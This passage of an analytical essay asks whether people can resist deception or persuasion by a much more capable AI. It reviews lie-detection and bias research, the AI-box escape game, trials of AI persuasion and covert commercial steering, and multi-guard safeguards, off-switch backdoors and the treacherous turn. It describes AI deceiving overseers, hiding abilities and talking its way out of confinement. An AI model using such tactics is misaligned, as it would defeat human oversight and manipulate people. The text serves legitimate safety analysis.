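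This undermines the shopkeeper's confidence, but it doesn't support the retort either. If confident people are no better or worse than others at spotting lies, her certainty is almost no evidence either way about whether the bookkeeper could fool her.

Confidence predicts so little partly because people barely differ in their ability to detect lies. In a later analysis, Bond and DePaulo compared individual judges and found only minute differences in skill. Science News' *Lie defectives* quotes Bond's conclusion that "deception judgments depend more on the liar than the judge". People believed liars who seemed credible more often than honest speakers who didn't. Confidence may be a better guide in fields where skill varies a lot, such as chess, where a player who expects to beat her neighbour is often right.

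Somebody could become sure that she is good at spotting lies when she isn't. If people have told a shopkeeper a hundred lies and she has caught twenty, she remembers the twenty as successes and the other eighty as ordinary conversations. Experts generally need to find out how well they did to improve, as Sotala pointed out about forecasters, but the victim of a successful lie doesn't find out.

### Spotting AI-made faces, videos and text

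Several experiments have asked people to spot material made by AI and to say how sure they were. In *Fooled Twice* (2021), Köbis, Doležalová and Soraperra showed people real videos and deepfakes, which are videos that AI has altered to show something that never happened. People couldn't reliably tell them apart, usually erred by taking fakes for real, and overestimated how well they had done. Neither a warning about the dangers of deepfakes nor a cash reward for accuracy helped.

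Miller, Steward and colleagues (2023) found in *AI Hyperrealism* that their 124 participants judged AI-made pictures of white faces to be human more often than they did photographs of actual white people. Those who made the most mistakes were also the most confident, so confidence was a sign of error rather than merely uninformative. The participants probably used clues that misled them, such as how well proportioned a face looked. Someone who consistently applies a wrong rule will feel surer than someone who is guessing, and will also do worse.

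But people can learn this kind of task. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) asked readers to say which of 300 articles AI had written. The majority vote of five people who often used chatbots for writing was wrong on only one article, so those readers had good reason to be confident.

All three experiments used AI systems that newer ones have since surpassed, so the accuracy figures are out of date. The readers' skill could become outdated just as quickly, because they had learned the habits of particular models. A confident reader would need to keep testing herself on new models, and she might not know when her skill no longer worked.

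### Being told and being shown

Psychologists call the belief that other people can be deceived or persuaded but oneself cannot the *illusion of invulnerability*. *Dispelling the Illusion of Invulnerability* (Sagarin, Cialdini and colleagues, 2002) reports three experiments on how to make students more resistant to misleading advertisements, mainly ones that appeal to authority. An honest advertisement of this kind shows a real expert talking about her own subject, while a dishonest one might show a celebrity with no relevant knowledge or an actor dressed as an expert.

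In the first experiment, the researchers used examples to teach students this difference, then asked them how persuasive they found other advertisements. Compared with students who hadn't had the lesson, they found dishonest advertisements less persuasive and honest ones more persuasive. The lesson was mainly meant to build resistance to dishonest advertisements, but it did more to reduce misplaced suspicion of honest ones.

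In the second experiment, the students applied the lesson to kinds of advertisement it hadn't covered, and they still did so after a delay. The effect also appeared outside the laboratory.

The third experiment dealt with the illusion itself. The researchers told one group of students that they, too, could fall for such advertisements. They had another group judge a dishonest advertisement with a fake stockbroker in it, then pointed out that anyone who had found it even somewhat convincing had been fooled. The students who had seen themselves fooled resisted dishonest advertisements the most, while merely telling students that they were vulnerable helped much less.

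This is the best evidence that confidence itself makes people less guarded, because the researchers changed the students' confidence and measured the effect. However, the demonstration also gave students an extra example to learn from, and may have made them embarrassed to call the next advertisement convincing. Rating an advertisement also isn't the same as buying the product. Somebody had just explained the trick to the students, so the experiment doesn't show whether feeling vulnerable would have helped against a trick they had never heard of.

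Still, a warning had no effect in the deepfake experiment, which fits the difference between telling people they can be fooled and showing them. Reading about the illusion of invulnerability probably does little to reduce it.

### The bias blind spot

People make a similar exception for themselves when they think about bias. In *The Bias Blind Spot* (2002), Pronin, Lin and Ross described common biases to people, such as taking credit for success while blaming circumstances for failure, and asked them how strongly they and others showed each one. The ratings below run from 1 (not at all) to 9 (strongly).

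| Who answered | What they rated | Themselves | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 Stanford students | eight biases, compared with the average American | 5.31 | 6.75 |
| 30 Stanford students | eight biases, compared with classmates | 5.05 | 5.85 |
| The same 30 students | procrastination, fear of public speaking and underestimating how long a task will take | 5.68 | 5.05 |

The last row suggests that people think they are less biased than others because they rarely notice their own biases. Students do notice when they put off an essay, and they rated themselves slightly worse than their classmates on such faults, though that difference could be chance. Seventy-six travellers at San Francisco airport answered in the same way, claiming to be less prone than other travellers only to the biases that people rarely notice in themselves. Being deceived is like these biases, because a person who notices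 the deception is no longer deceived.

In a follow-up study, 91 students compared themselves with other Stanford students on traits such as dependability and selfishness, and 79 of them rated themselves better than average overall. They then read that 70–80% of people do this, and said how an objective measure would rate them. Only 19 of the 79 (24%) said they had rated themselves too highly. Most said they had been accurate, and 13% thought they had been too modest.

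The 24% is less damning than it sounds because some of those students were right. If about half of the 91 were above average, then up to 45 of the 79 could have been right, and at least 34 must have been wrong. None of them could tell by introspection which group they were in. Only 19 admitted they were wrong, so at least 15 were still fooling themselves after somebody had described the mistake to them.

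Mandel, Collins and colleagues (2022), in *Hypothesized drivers of the bias blind spot*, found the same gap among more than a thousand Canadians and Americans, but they doubt that blindness to one's own bias explains all of it. Participants first read that psychologists have found a certain bias, and are then asked whether the average person shows it. It would be odd to say no, but nothing in the question implies that the participants have the bias too. In the first experiment, about 74% of participants put other people above the middle of the scale, and about 50% put themselves there. Mandel and colleagues found more support for this explanation than for the two others they tested.

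Their second experiment also tested people directly for six biases. On five of the six, people who thought they were less biased than others were no less biased. Confidence is a similarly poor guide to how well people spot lies.

It is less clear whether a bias blind spot does any harm. In *Bias Blind Spot*, Scopelliti, Morewedge and colleagues (2015) had 178 people guess the weight of household objects from pictures, then see someone else's estimate and revise their own if they wished. On average, people with a small blind spot moved about 22% of the way towards the other estimate, and people with a large one moved about 16%. In another experiment, participants read an article about the mistake of blaming people's character for things their circumstances explain. Reading it reduced the mistake, but less so among people with a large blind spot.

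Scopelliti and colleagues didn't change anybody's blind spot, so something else about these people may explain both results. A person who takes less advice is also harder to mislead. If the other estimates had come from a liar, the people with large blind spots would have been slightly more accurate than the rest. Confidence could therefore protect someone from a deceiver who has to change her mind, but endanger her if she already believes him and her friends are trying to warn her.

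### Are clever people easier to fool?

In 2012, West, Meserve and Stanovich reported that people who did better on reasoning tests had, if anything, larger bias blind spots. A New Yorker article presented this as a reason "why smart people are stupid". A comment in the LessWrong discussion *the new yorker article on cognitive biases* disputes this reading, pointing out that the researchers found that ability didn't shrink the blind spot but also said that abler people are less prone to most of the biases psychologists have studied.

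In Mandel and colleagues' data, abler people had slightly larger blind spots. The correlation was 0.20, so someone in the abler half had about a 56% chance of being in the half with the larger blind spot. But abler people did better on three of the six bias tasks, including one that tested whether an irrelevant number would pull their estimates towards it. Greater ability seems to reduce some mistakes without making people better at recognising the ones they still make.

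Stanovich (2013) reports that intelligence has very little to do with *myside bias*, the habit of weighing evidence in favour of what one already thinks. In one task, people tended to give more arguments for their own position than against it, and more intelligent people did so just as much. Intelligent people may therefore be no harder or easier to fool than anyone else when a deceiver tells them what they already believe.

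Studies of false news mostly find that analytic thinkers are harder to fool. Pennycook and Rand (2019), in *Lazy, Not Biased*, gave people puzzles with a tempting wrong answer, then showed them true and false headlines. Those who resisted the tempting answers were better at telling true headlines from false ones, even when a false headline suited their politics. Sultan and colleagues (2024), in *Susceptibility to Online Misinformation*, combined data from 31 experiments on 11,561 people and also found that analytic thinkers did better, while education made no significant difference. Thinking a claim through seems to protect people more than having a degree does, at least when they can test the claim against what they know.

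### Fraud victims and famous dupes

Real frauds provide evidence from outside the laboratory. In a 2006 study for an American investor-education foundation, the Consumer Fraud Research Group found that victims of investment fraud knew more about finance than other people, but victims of lottery fraud did not.

This doesn't show that financial knowledge makes people gullible, because swindlers choose whom to approach. Suppose they offer a fake investment to 300 people who have savings and understand finance, and to 100 people who don't understand finance. If 5% of the first group and 10% of the second hand over money, 15 of the 25 victims will understand finance, even though people in that group are half as likely to fall for the offer.

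Studies that compare people more directly support the same conclusion. Engels, Kumar and Philip (2020), in *Financial Literacy and Fraud Detection*, found that people who knew more about finance were somewhat better at detecting fraud. Gamble and colleagues (2014) found that older Americans who overestimated their financial knowledge were more likely to have been victims. This gives some support to the idea that confidence does harm, but it comes from a survey rather than an experiment, and people who overrate their knowledge may also take more financial risks, which would bring them more offers from swindlers.

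Feeling vulnerable isn't enough to make people careful. *Caught in the Scammer's Net* surveyed over 11,000 internet users for AARP, an organisation for older Americans. It found that people were very worried about online fraud, yet many didn't take basic precautions.

People who argue that nobody is safe from being fooled often cite the theoretical physicist Paul Frampton. In *The Professor, the Bikini Model and the Suitcase Full of Trouble* (2013), Maxine Swann describes his trip to South America in 2012 to meet a model he believed he had been corresponding with online. She never appeared. He agreed to carry a suitcase he thought was hers, and police at Buenos Aires airport found two kilograms of cocaine in it. A friend had warned him that there would be cocaine in the lining. Frampton said criminals had tricked him, but an Argentine court convicted him of smuggling. Citing him as a clever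 person who was fooled therefore means accepting his account over the court's.

Around 1980 the conjuror James Randi set out to fool researchers at a laboratory for psychical research at Washington University in St Louis, headed by the physicist Peter Phillips. He arranged for two young magicians, Steve Shaw and Michael Edwards, to volunteer there. Randi had written to the laboratory beforehand, offering to help catch cheats. The researchers took many of the magicians' tricks for promising signs of psychic powers. When the researchers eventually tightened their controls, the feats largely stopped, and Randi revealed the hoax in 1983.

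Cases like these prove that intelligence and scientific training don't make a person immune. We can't tell from them how often clever people are fooled, or whether others would have done better, because physicists who deleted the message don't get reported. The laboratory case suggests one reason scientists might be poor at detecting deception. They study things like metal, which don't try to deceive them, so a physicist can have a brilliant career without ever practising against something that does. A conjuror with no scientific training knew what to look for, and the controls worked once the laboratory used them.

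### When the liar is far more capable

The liars in Bond and DePaulo's experiments were ordinary people, so 54% isn't an estimate of how often anyone would see through a superintelligence. Accuracy can fall below the 50% expected from guessing, as it did with the AI-made faces. A deceiver that had worked out which signs people trust could make its lies look more honest than other people's truths. Bond's finding that the liar matters more than the judge gives this some support, although it comes from comparing human liars with one another.

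A person who watches for nervousness would also have nothing to watch in an AI that writes messages, because it has no body language. But people have never caught many lies by watching the liar. They usually rely on evidence such as records, witnesses and missing money. This evidence would work against an AI to the extent that the AI couldn't tamper with it or make it look innocent.

Analytic thinking should protect people least where they have nothing to compare a claim with. A careful reader can reject a false headline because it conflicts with what she already knows. If an AI explained a plan that relied on facts nobody else had discovered, or misled her using only true statements, she would have fewer such conflicts to notice. There might also be arguments that can fool only someone clever enough to follow them. That is a guess, which none of the experiments above tested.

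The findings about confidence carry over better, because they describe the people being deceived. Someone who can't tell how well she resists human liars has no obvious way to tell how well she would resist a better one. Even well-founded confidence might not help, since success against weaker opponents is little evidence of how she would do against a much stronger one. A chess club champion who has beaten everyone in town, for example, has learned little about her chances against Stockfish. Trials of AI persuasion, and games in which a person plays the role of an AI trying to talk its way out of confinement, come closer to testing how well people would resist a more capable agent.

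In Sagarin's research, students resisted dishonest advertisements best after someone had fooled them and then told them so. People who play the chess engine Stockfish similarly learn at the end of every game that they were outplayed. If a superintelligence deceived people successfully, they would not find out, and because they couldn't remember being fooled, they would grow a little more confident each year that they couldn't be.

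## Can a person stay safe by resolving to refuse?

A person who admits she couldn't tell when someone was fooling her may still feel she can protect herself by deciding in advance to say no, whatever she hears. She then doesn't have to spot the trick. For example, a shopkeeper who never lends money to her staff can't be talked into a loan by a sad story her bookkeeper has invented, because she would refuse even if the story were true.

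The last question in Yudkowsky's quiz-show dialogue is what a superintelligence could do to a human mind by talking to it. Soberskeptic, one of the characters, grants that con artists, politicians and prophets have achieved a great deal by talking, but he sees no evidence that any mind could do much better. He argues that even if some sequence of words would make a particular person obey, a superintelligence might be unable to work it out from that person's social media profile. He adds that people are stubborn, so they can refuse to believe anything it tells them.

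Oldhand replies that a superintelligence would treat a brain as a security researcher treats a computer, as a system to search for inputs that change its behaviour. It wouldn't need to overcome a person's stubbornness by argument if it could find a way round it. Oldhand adds that the stubborn person's confidence may itself be useful to the AI. If he decides that nothing it says could affect him, he will feel strong and independent, and will think it safe to keep talking to it for as long as he likes without any other precautions. Soberskeptic answers that Oldhand obviously doesn't want him to believe that he can't be affected, but that he believes it anyway.

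A resolution to refuse covers only the requests a person recognises as requests. A shopkeeper who resolves never to lend money is protected when someone asks for a loan, but not when her bookkeeper recommends a supplier. If he knows that she always does the opposite of what he suggests, he can suggest the opposite of what he wants. Feeling secure is as poor a guide here as confidence is in spotting lies, because people who have already been manipulated may feel just as secure as people who can't be.

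But this reply can explain any outcome. If Soberskeptic had decided that he was vulnerable and walked away, a superintelligence might have wanted that too. Oldhand has shown that feeling secure is no evidence of being secure, but he has not shown that anyone could manipulate Soberskeptic.

The comparison with a computer doesn't prove that the right words could make a person do anything. What people do depends partly on what they hear, but a lift also responds to its buttons, and no combination of them will make it leave the building. Even if the right words exist, the AI has to find them. Oldhand assumes that the AI has a detailed model of the listener's brain, but an AI exchanging text with a stranger would have to build that model from the stranger's replies, and a clumsy attempt might end the conversation.

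### The AI-box game

People had told Yudkowsky that developers could keep a dangerous AI in sealed hardware, with only a text link to its programmers, and that nothing it said could persuade them to let it out. In 2002, he offered to play the AI in a game, with one of these people as the gatekeeper. They would talk in a private chat for at least two hours, and Yudkowsky would pay $10 if the gatekeeper had not let him out by the end.

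The first two games had no agreed rules except secrecy and the minimum time. Afterwards Yudkowsky wrote a fuller set, and says he had already kept to the AI player's part of it:

- The gatekeeper has to release the AI knowingly and willingly, so tricking him into typing the words doesn't count.
- The AI player can't offer or threaten anything outside the game.
- Within the game, the AI player can lie and manipulate freely, and decides the result of any test the gatekeeper runs on the imaginary AI.
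- The gatekeeper can refuse for any reason or none, and can drop out of character, but has to keep talking until the time is up.
- Neither player reveals what happened, apart from the result, unless both agree.

Nathan Russell let Yudkowsky out in March 2002. David McFadzean, who played for $20 that July, let him out too. People then began offering thousands of dollars if he could convince them. He checked that they could afford to lose the money, then played three more games. He won the first and lost the other two. He stopped because he didn't like the person he became when he started to lose. He has said only that he used no special trick and won "the hard way".

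Other people have repeated the game with mixed results. Tuxedage reports one win as the AI and one as the gatekeeper in *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*. Another gatekeeper beat Tuxedage but was much less confident afterwards, because he had assumed that an argument he couldn't imagine couldn't exist. *i played as ai in ai box and it was generally frustrating* describes a game that the AI player lost and the opponent found uninteresting.

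The fullest account by a losing gatekeeper is *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*. The writer, a software engineer, thought losing was impossible and at first saw no point in playing. A housemate who knew the writer well played the AI. After about four hours the writer gave in, exhausted, and concluded that "my mind is less defensible than I thought".

### Secret games between volunteers

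Yudkowsky calls the results "strictly anecdotal". Three wins in five games would fit a true success rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%, even if he had picked his opponents at random. He picked the first two because they supported boxing AI and said they couldn't imagine how even a superhuman AI would persuade them. The later ones seemed to him more curious than convinced that an AI couldn't persuade them. Neither group is representative of the people who would guard a real AI.

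The published record may also leave out many games that the AI player lost. Commenters on the software engineer's account mentioned winning easily as gatekeepers, and one wondered whether others didn't bother to report such games. If AI players win 10 games in 100, and people write up every AI win but only one in nine AI losses, readers will see ten wins and ten losses.

Secrecy makes the wins hard to interpret. Yudkowsky wanted to stop critics from reading a transcript and deciding that they would have resisted that argument. He has a point, because a persuader would have used a different argument on them. Secrecy also lets players say things they wouldn't want strangers to read. But outsiders can't rule out that a gatekeeper gave in to draw attention to AI risk, or agreed to pretend. One reader of the dialogue contrasted the game with the security research described in the dialogue, which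 convinced people because the researchers published their demonstrations. A commenter on the later game suggested a sensible compromise, in which a trusted third party would read the transcript and say only whether the AI player had won through publicity-seeking or pretence.

Another problem is that every gatekeeper knows nothing terrible will happen if he opens the box. A large bet would give him a reason to refuse, but the usual objection is that it would distort the game in the other direction, because he might refuse even if the AI player had convinced him that his character should agree. That objection is fair, but a real gatekeeper would have far stronger reasons to refuse than a volunteer does. Yudkowsky's third win is therefore the most impressive result, because that gatekeeper had offered to pay if he lost.

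Two commenters on the software engineer's account tried to test this by offering to bet at least $10,000 against $1,000 that no human could talk them into opening the box. An AI player with better than a one in eleven chance of winning should want such a bet, if she can afford to lose $1,000.

If the reports are honest, the games show that an ordinary human can sometimes persuade a person who can't imagine being persuaded by anyone. They don't give a useful estimate of how often this happens, and they are an even weaker guide to how often a superintelligence would succeed.

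### AI against champion debaters

Controlled trials are much better evidence about persuasion, although they ask people to change an opinion rather than break a resolution. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate either another person or GPT-4 for about ten minutes. Some opponents also received basic facts about the participant, such as age and political party. When GPT-4 had these facts, the odds that participants would agree more with their opponent were 81% higher than when the opponent was a person without them. When GPT-4 lacked the facts, its advantage over such a person was small enough to be chance.

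*Author Correction* (2026) reported a calculation error in this result. The difference between GPT-4 with and without personal facts was not statistically significant, though many people had taken it as proof that AI persuades better when it knows its audience. About three in four participants realised that they were debating an AI, so GPT-4's advantage didn't depend on passing for human.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports much larger experiments, in which 76,977 people in the UK talked to one of 19 AI models about one of 707 political issues. People rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. Models told only to be as persuasive as possible shifted people's ratings 8.3 points more than those of a control group. Telling the models to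 concentrate on facts and evidence raised the difference to 10.6 points. Tailoring the argument to the person added less than half a point. The methods that made the models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

The hardest test so far compared AI with competitive and professional persuaders. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000. Many later had two four-hour coaching sessions, where they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. The table gives the average change in people's agreement compared with people who had a neutral chat.

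| Persuader in the 2026 trial | Change in agreement (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI limited to human speed and message length | about 9.7 |
| AI without these limits | about 13.9 |

Among people who started out opposed to the AI's position, 48% ended up supporting it. The AI was also better at raising money than canvassers from a firm that had spent years collecting for Save the Children. Each participant had a £1 bonus and could donate any part of it. The canvassers increased the average donation by about 7 pence, and the AI increased it by about 21 pence.

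The AI seems to have won mostly by saying more. It replied almost instantly with 294 words on average, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers made it write as slowly and briefly as a debater, it did no better than the coached debaters. The number of checkable claims in a conversation strongly predicted how much people's views shifted, and false claims persuaded people about as well as true ones. People's sense that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to the share of its claims that were false.

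When the researchers asked people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

Nobody in these trials had resolved to refuse, or had much reason to. Someone who changes her view of a tax policy after hearing a stranger's facts may still firmly refuse to open a box. People's actions can also differ from their opinions, which is why *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) measured whether people signed real petitions. The trials show that today's AI can beat the best available humans at ordinary persuasion in writing, but they don't measure how much persuasion it takes to break a firm resolution.

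### Influence that people don't notice

Resolving to refuse doesn't protect a person from influence they don't notice. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, tested this with 2,012 regular readers of e-books, who each chose a book to keep. The researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored. Of the readers who used a search engine that listed sponsored books near the top, 22% chose one, about what chance would give. When a chatbot was told to promote those books, 61% chose one, and only 22% of the readers reported noticing any steering.

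Telling the chatbot to hide what it was doing cut its success to 41%, but only 15% of readers then noticed. Warning readers and labelling the sponsored books made surprisingly little difference, since 56% still chose one. Perhaps they didn't mind, because a sponsored book can still be good. When readers learned which books the chatbot had promoted, the share who preferred their book to a dollar in cash fell by only about five percentage points.

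Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) found a very different result in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a chatbot and gave 3,160 American voters four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally. The researchers estimate that this would change about one vote in 100 in a referendum, compared with about 21 in 100 for a single open conversation about the policy, which they tested on another group.

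The hidden campaign failed partly because the chatbot rarely found an opening. Even after the researchers added news stories and suggested topics to create more openings, 40% of users never saw basic income mentioned. But people who had more conversations that mentioned it weren't more persuaded, so lack of opportunity can't be the whole explanation. Users also noticed something, rating the chatbot slightly more biased than the control group did, and were slightly less willing to keep using it.

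The results of the two experiments are consistent if we consider what people wanted from the chatbot. The readers had asked it to recommend a book, and many probably had no firm favourite. The voters already had an opinion and had usually asked about something else. Hidden influence seems easiest over decisions that people have already partly delegated. For example, a bookkeeper whose employer has asked him to find a supplier could influence that choice much more easily than he could change her politics with remarks while they go over the accounts.

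Researchers can rarely study hidden influence on people who don't know they are in a study. A group at the University of Zurich did so on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. In April 2025, the forum's moderators revealed that the group had posted AI-written comments there for months without telling its users. Some of the accounts claimed personal experiences, such as surviving rape or working as a trauma counsellor. In a draft paper, the group reported that its comments changed people's minds several times as often as human comments usually did, and that no user had said they suspected AI was writing them.

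The moderators objected that users had never agreed to take part, that the forum banned undisclosed AI comments, and that the false life stories were manipulative. Some comments also relied on personal characteristics that an AI had guessed from users' earlier posts. The researchers defended the work as important and said they had checked each comment for harm before posting it, but they decided not to publish. Their figures come from an unreviewed draft, and the people studied had come to the forum willing to change their minds. The secrecy did make the experiment realistic, whereas Velez and colleagues' users knew they were in a study and that they might meet persuasive material, which may have put them on their guard.

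### Is there a ceiling on persuasion?

If even a perfect persuader could move people only a little, a resolution to refuse would nearly always hold. Several findings suggest that persuasion is limited in this way. Its effects fade, and the conversations that produce large effects are rare outside paid studies. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated in 2025 that training a model with ten times as much computing power would add only 1.6 points to its persuasive effect. *A meta-analysis of the persuasive power of large language models* found no significant difference in persuasiveness between the GPT-3, GPT-4 and Claude 3 families, although it compared only a dozen results.

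The AI's main advantage over the debaters may also be close to its limit. In the 2026 trial it wrote about 1,900 words per conversation, which takes about eight minutes to read at 240 words a minute, and the typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. An AI that wrote twice as much would leave people no time to answer. To be more persuasive, an AI would need more of people's time or would have to choose what it said more skilfully.

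On the other hand, the best humans clearly hadn't reached the limit, since the AI moved people about 40% further than coached champions did. Training also mattered more than size. Two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart, which is more than the estimated gain from a hundredfold increase in computing power. Nobody knows what an AI could achieve if it understood people much better than any person does.

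Averages can also hide differences between people, which matter when keeping an AI in a box. An average change of 14 points could mean that everyone moved by 14, or that one person in seven moved by nearly 100 and the rest didn't move at all. An AI trying to escape needs to persuade only one person with the power to release it. If it could talk to 300 such people, and each had an independent 1% chance of agreeing, there would be about a 95% chance that at least one would agree. But nearly all the others would have heard it try, and any of them could raise the alarm.

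People who expect a high ceiling on persuasion, or none, put most weight on long relationships. Someone in love may ignore what she knows about her partner, and a ten-minute debate with a stranger can't measure that effect. An AI adviser could be right and useful for years before it told its first important lie. A politician who had once regretted ignoring its advice would be inclined to trust it. If her staff used the same AI to prepare their reports, the reports would seem to confirm the lie independently. If she checks one in twenty of the AI's surprising claims, she has a 95% chance of missing a single lie among them, however suspicious she is when she does check.

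The opposing view is that leaders already know how to deal with biased advisers. Military, scientific and economic experts often exaggerate the importance of their own subjects, so leaders discount what they say and ask someone else. Rival advisers, including rival AI systems, have reasons to expose one another's mistakes. This should work fairly well while leaders can still follow the arguments, but it would be less effective if AI advice became so much better than anyone else's that leaders who stopped to question it kept losing to those who didn't.

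The trials so far give little evidence that AI becomes much more persuasive by knowing the individual or talking to them for weeks. Personal facts added almost nothing, and eight weeks of hidden persuasion did less than one open conversation. But having a list of demographic facts is very different from knowing someone well, and Velez and colleagues' users had known their chatbot for only a month when the hidden persuasion began. Hackenburg and colleagues note that all their persuaders were strangers to the people they talked to. No trial has yet tested a persuader whom people have depended on for years.

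### Protection that doesn't rely on willpower

Banks fit vaults with time locks rather than rely on a manager's resolve, so that she can't open the vault at night even if someone threatens or persuades her. The AI-box game deliberately removes every protection of this kind because its purpose is to test willpower alone. The gatekeeper has sole power to release the AI and can't consult friends. If he asks for a week to think, the AI player can announce that a week has passed. A commenter on one of the games said he would really respond to a clever argument by sleeping on it and asking some other smart people, which the rules don't allow.

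Some experimental evidence supports waiting before an irreversible decision. In the 2025 experiments, only about 40% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained a month later, so a month's wait would let much of the effect of one persuasive conversation wear off. The wait helps only if the AI can't use the month for more conversations.

Requiring other people's consent can help far more, but the details matter. Suppose an AI has a 20% chance of persuading any one of three guards:

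- If all three have to agree and their weaknesses are unrelated, it succeeds 0.8% of the time.
- If any one of them can release it, it succeeds 49% of the time, so adding guards has made things worse.
- If all three have to agree but the same argument works on all of them or none, it succeeds 20% of the time, as if there were only one guard.

Yudkowsky suggested games with a committee of gatekeepers. In a later discussion, some people thought a group of mutually suspicious guards would be much harder to persuade than one. Others replied that each guard brings new weaknesses, and that the AI could win over the weakest first and use that person to help persuade the rest. A rule that removes any guard who begins to waver would make this harder, but only if the others notice the wavering.

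Limiting contact reduces what an AI can say. Twenty yes-or-no answers can carry only about a million different messages, while a page of text can carry far more. The AI could still mislead people with a yes or a no, for example by approving a plan whose consequences they don't understand. If people ignored everything it said, they would be safe from its arguments but would have little reason to build it.

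Outsiders can add protection without taking part in the conversation. Velez and colleagues point out that a chatbot can only persuade people through what it writes, so auditors could regularly ask it the same questions and check whether its answers change. The questions would have to look like those of ordinary users, since AI models can often recognise a test.

These arrangements still depend on people to keep them in place. Suppose the shopkeeper asks her bank to require her sister's signature on every large payment. The bookkeeper now has to fool two people, and one of them never speaks to him. A year later he mentions that the second signature keeps delaying payments to suppliers, which is true, and the sisters agree to drop it.

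## Does the argument prove too much?

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson thinks it is too easy to imagine a clever enough opponent getting round any safeguard, as the bookkeeper got round the second signature. In *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism* (2022), Aaronson, who was then working on safety at OpenAI, described eight approaches to controlling a powerful AI, including an off switch, a sealed simulation, looking inside the neural network for signs of lying, and having AI systems argue against each other. He complained that Yudkowsky answers every proposal by saying that the AI will be smarter than that, and he called this a "fully general counterargument".

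*Wizards and prophets of AI*, a draft essay for the blog The Roots of Progress, repeats the complaint and adds that people who argue this way seem to think intelligence approaches omnipotence as it grows. One reader replied that an argument can be general and still be valid. The reader argued that if someone is coming for you, has more options than you and knows how to use them, you are in trouble whatever you do.

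The reader is right, but a general argument may not help anyone choose what to do. "Everyone dies eventually" refutes any claim that a medicine makes people immortal, but it doesn't help a patient choose between two medicines. Similarly, "it will outsmart you" is a fair reply to someone who says a safeguard is perfect, but it doesn't show how much the safeguard would help.

Suppose an AI has to get past ten independent safeguards. If it has an 80% chance against each one, it will get past all ten only about 11% of the time. It would need a 99% chance against each to succeed about 90% of the time. To show that such a set of safeguards would probably fail, a proponent has to argue that the AI would almost certainly beat each one, or that a single trick would beat them all.

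### Safeguards the AI can know about

Some safeguards don't depend on the AI overlooking anything. Aaronson described research on planting a secret trigger in a simple neural network, so that nobody can find it without solving a mathematical problem thought to be too hard for any computer. He suggested using such a trigger as an off switch. The AI might suspect it had one and still be unable to remove it without rebuilding itself from scratch.

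Someone who still thinks the AI would outsmart the method has to say how, for example by solving the mathematical problem or getting the secret from the people who keep it. Either is possible. Nobody has proved that the problem is hard, and when Aaronson spoke it was an open question whether the method would work in deeper networks. But people can investigate each of these possibilities separately.

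The counterargument also doesn't apply to what people do before the AI exists, because an AI can't outwit anyone until it has been built. Yudkowsky and Soares want countries to cooperate to prevent anyone from building a superintelligence before people know how to make it safe.

Aaronson said that if the counterargument were valid, we might as well give up and enjoy the time we have left. He therefore found it more useful to assume that AI will emerge gradually enough for people to learn from their mistakes, which he also thought more likely. That assumption is reasonable for someone choosing which safeguard to work on, but someone deciding whether to support a halt can't assume away the case in which a halt would matter most. In the same session, Aaronson mentioned that the specialised chips used to train large models give regulators an obvious choke point.

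### God's reasons and an AI's plans

Philosophers of religion have long argued about a being whose plans people can't understand. In *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters* (2015), John Danaher compares Bostrom's treacherous turn with *sceptical theism*, a reply to the problem of evil.

The problem of evil starts from the premise that a perfectly good, all-powerful God would allow suffering only if some greater good required it. The philosopher William Rowe gave the example of a deer suffering in a forest fire with nobody there to see it. Rowe argued that the suffering seems pointless, so it probably is, and so there is probably no such God.

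Sceptical theists reject the step from "seems pointless" to "is probably pointless". They say people know of only some goods and evils, and have no good reason to think these are representative of all there are. Someone who looks into a stable and sees no horse can conclude there isn't one, but she can't rule out fleas just because she doesn't see any.

Danaher argues that Bostrom's defence of AI risk has the same structure:

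| Step | Sceptical theism | Treacherous turn |
|---|---|---|
| Belief | God exists | A superintelligence could be a grave danger |
| Objection | Some suffering seems pointless, so it probably is | An AI seems safe in repeated tests, so it probably is |
| Reply | God may have reasons beyond our understanding | The AI may have long-term plans that we can't detect |
| Result | Apparent pointlessness doesn't count against God | Apparent safety doesn't count against the danger |

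He accepts three differences. God is supposed to be as intelligent and powerful as possible, while a superintelligence is only much more intelligent and powerful than people. God is also supposed to have created everything, so everything is evidence about him. Sceptical theists deny that something is as bad as it looks, while Bostrom denies that something is as good as it looks.

A further difference helps Bostrom. Sceptical theists say only that God has reasons people can't see, but a treacherous AI would be trying to look safe. A shopkeeper who can't read a Latin inscription has no reason to think its author meant to mislead her, but she has very good reason to think so of a thief who keeps her accounts.

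### Absurd, or a reason for more caution?

Critics of sceptical theism say its doubts would also undermine ordinary moral judgments. Suppose someone walking in the woods finds a child tied to a tree, bleeding and close to death. She should obviously call an ambulance. But if any suffering might serve a greater good she knows nothing about, she can't be confident that helping is right.

Danaher thinks doubts about AI could also spread, but only to other AI systems. Bostrom suggests that an AI might hide its abilities as well as its aims, for example by failing hard tests on purpose. In that case, Danaher says, a machine that seems too simple to be dangerous might be hiding what it can do. His examples were Google's self-driving car and Watson, IBM's quiz-playing computer.

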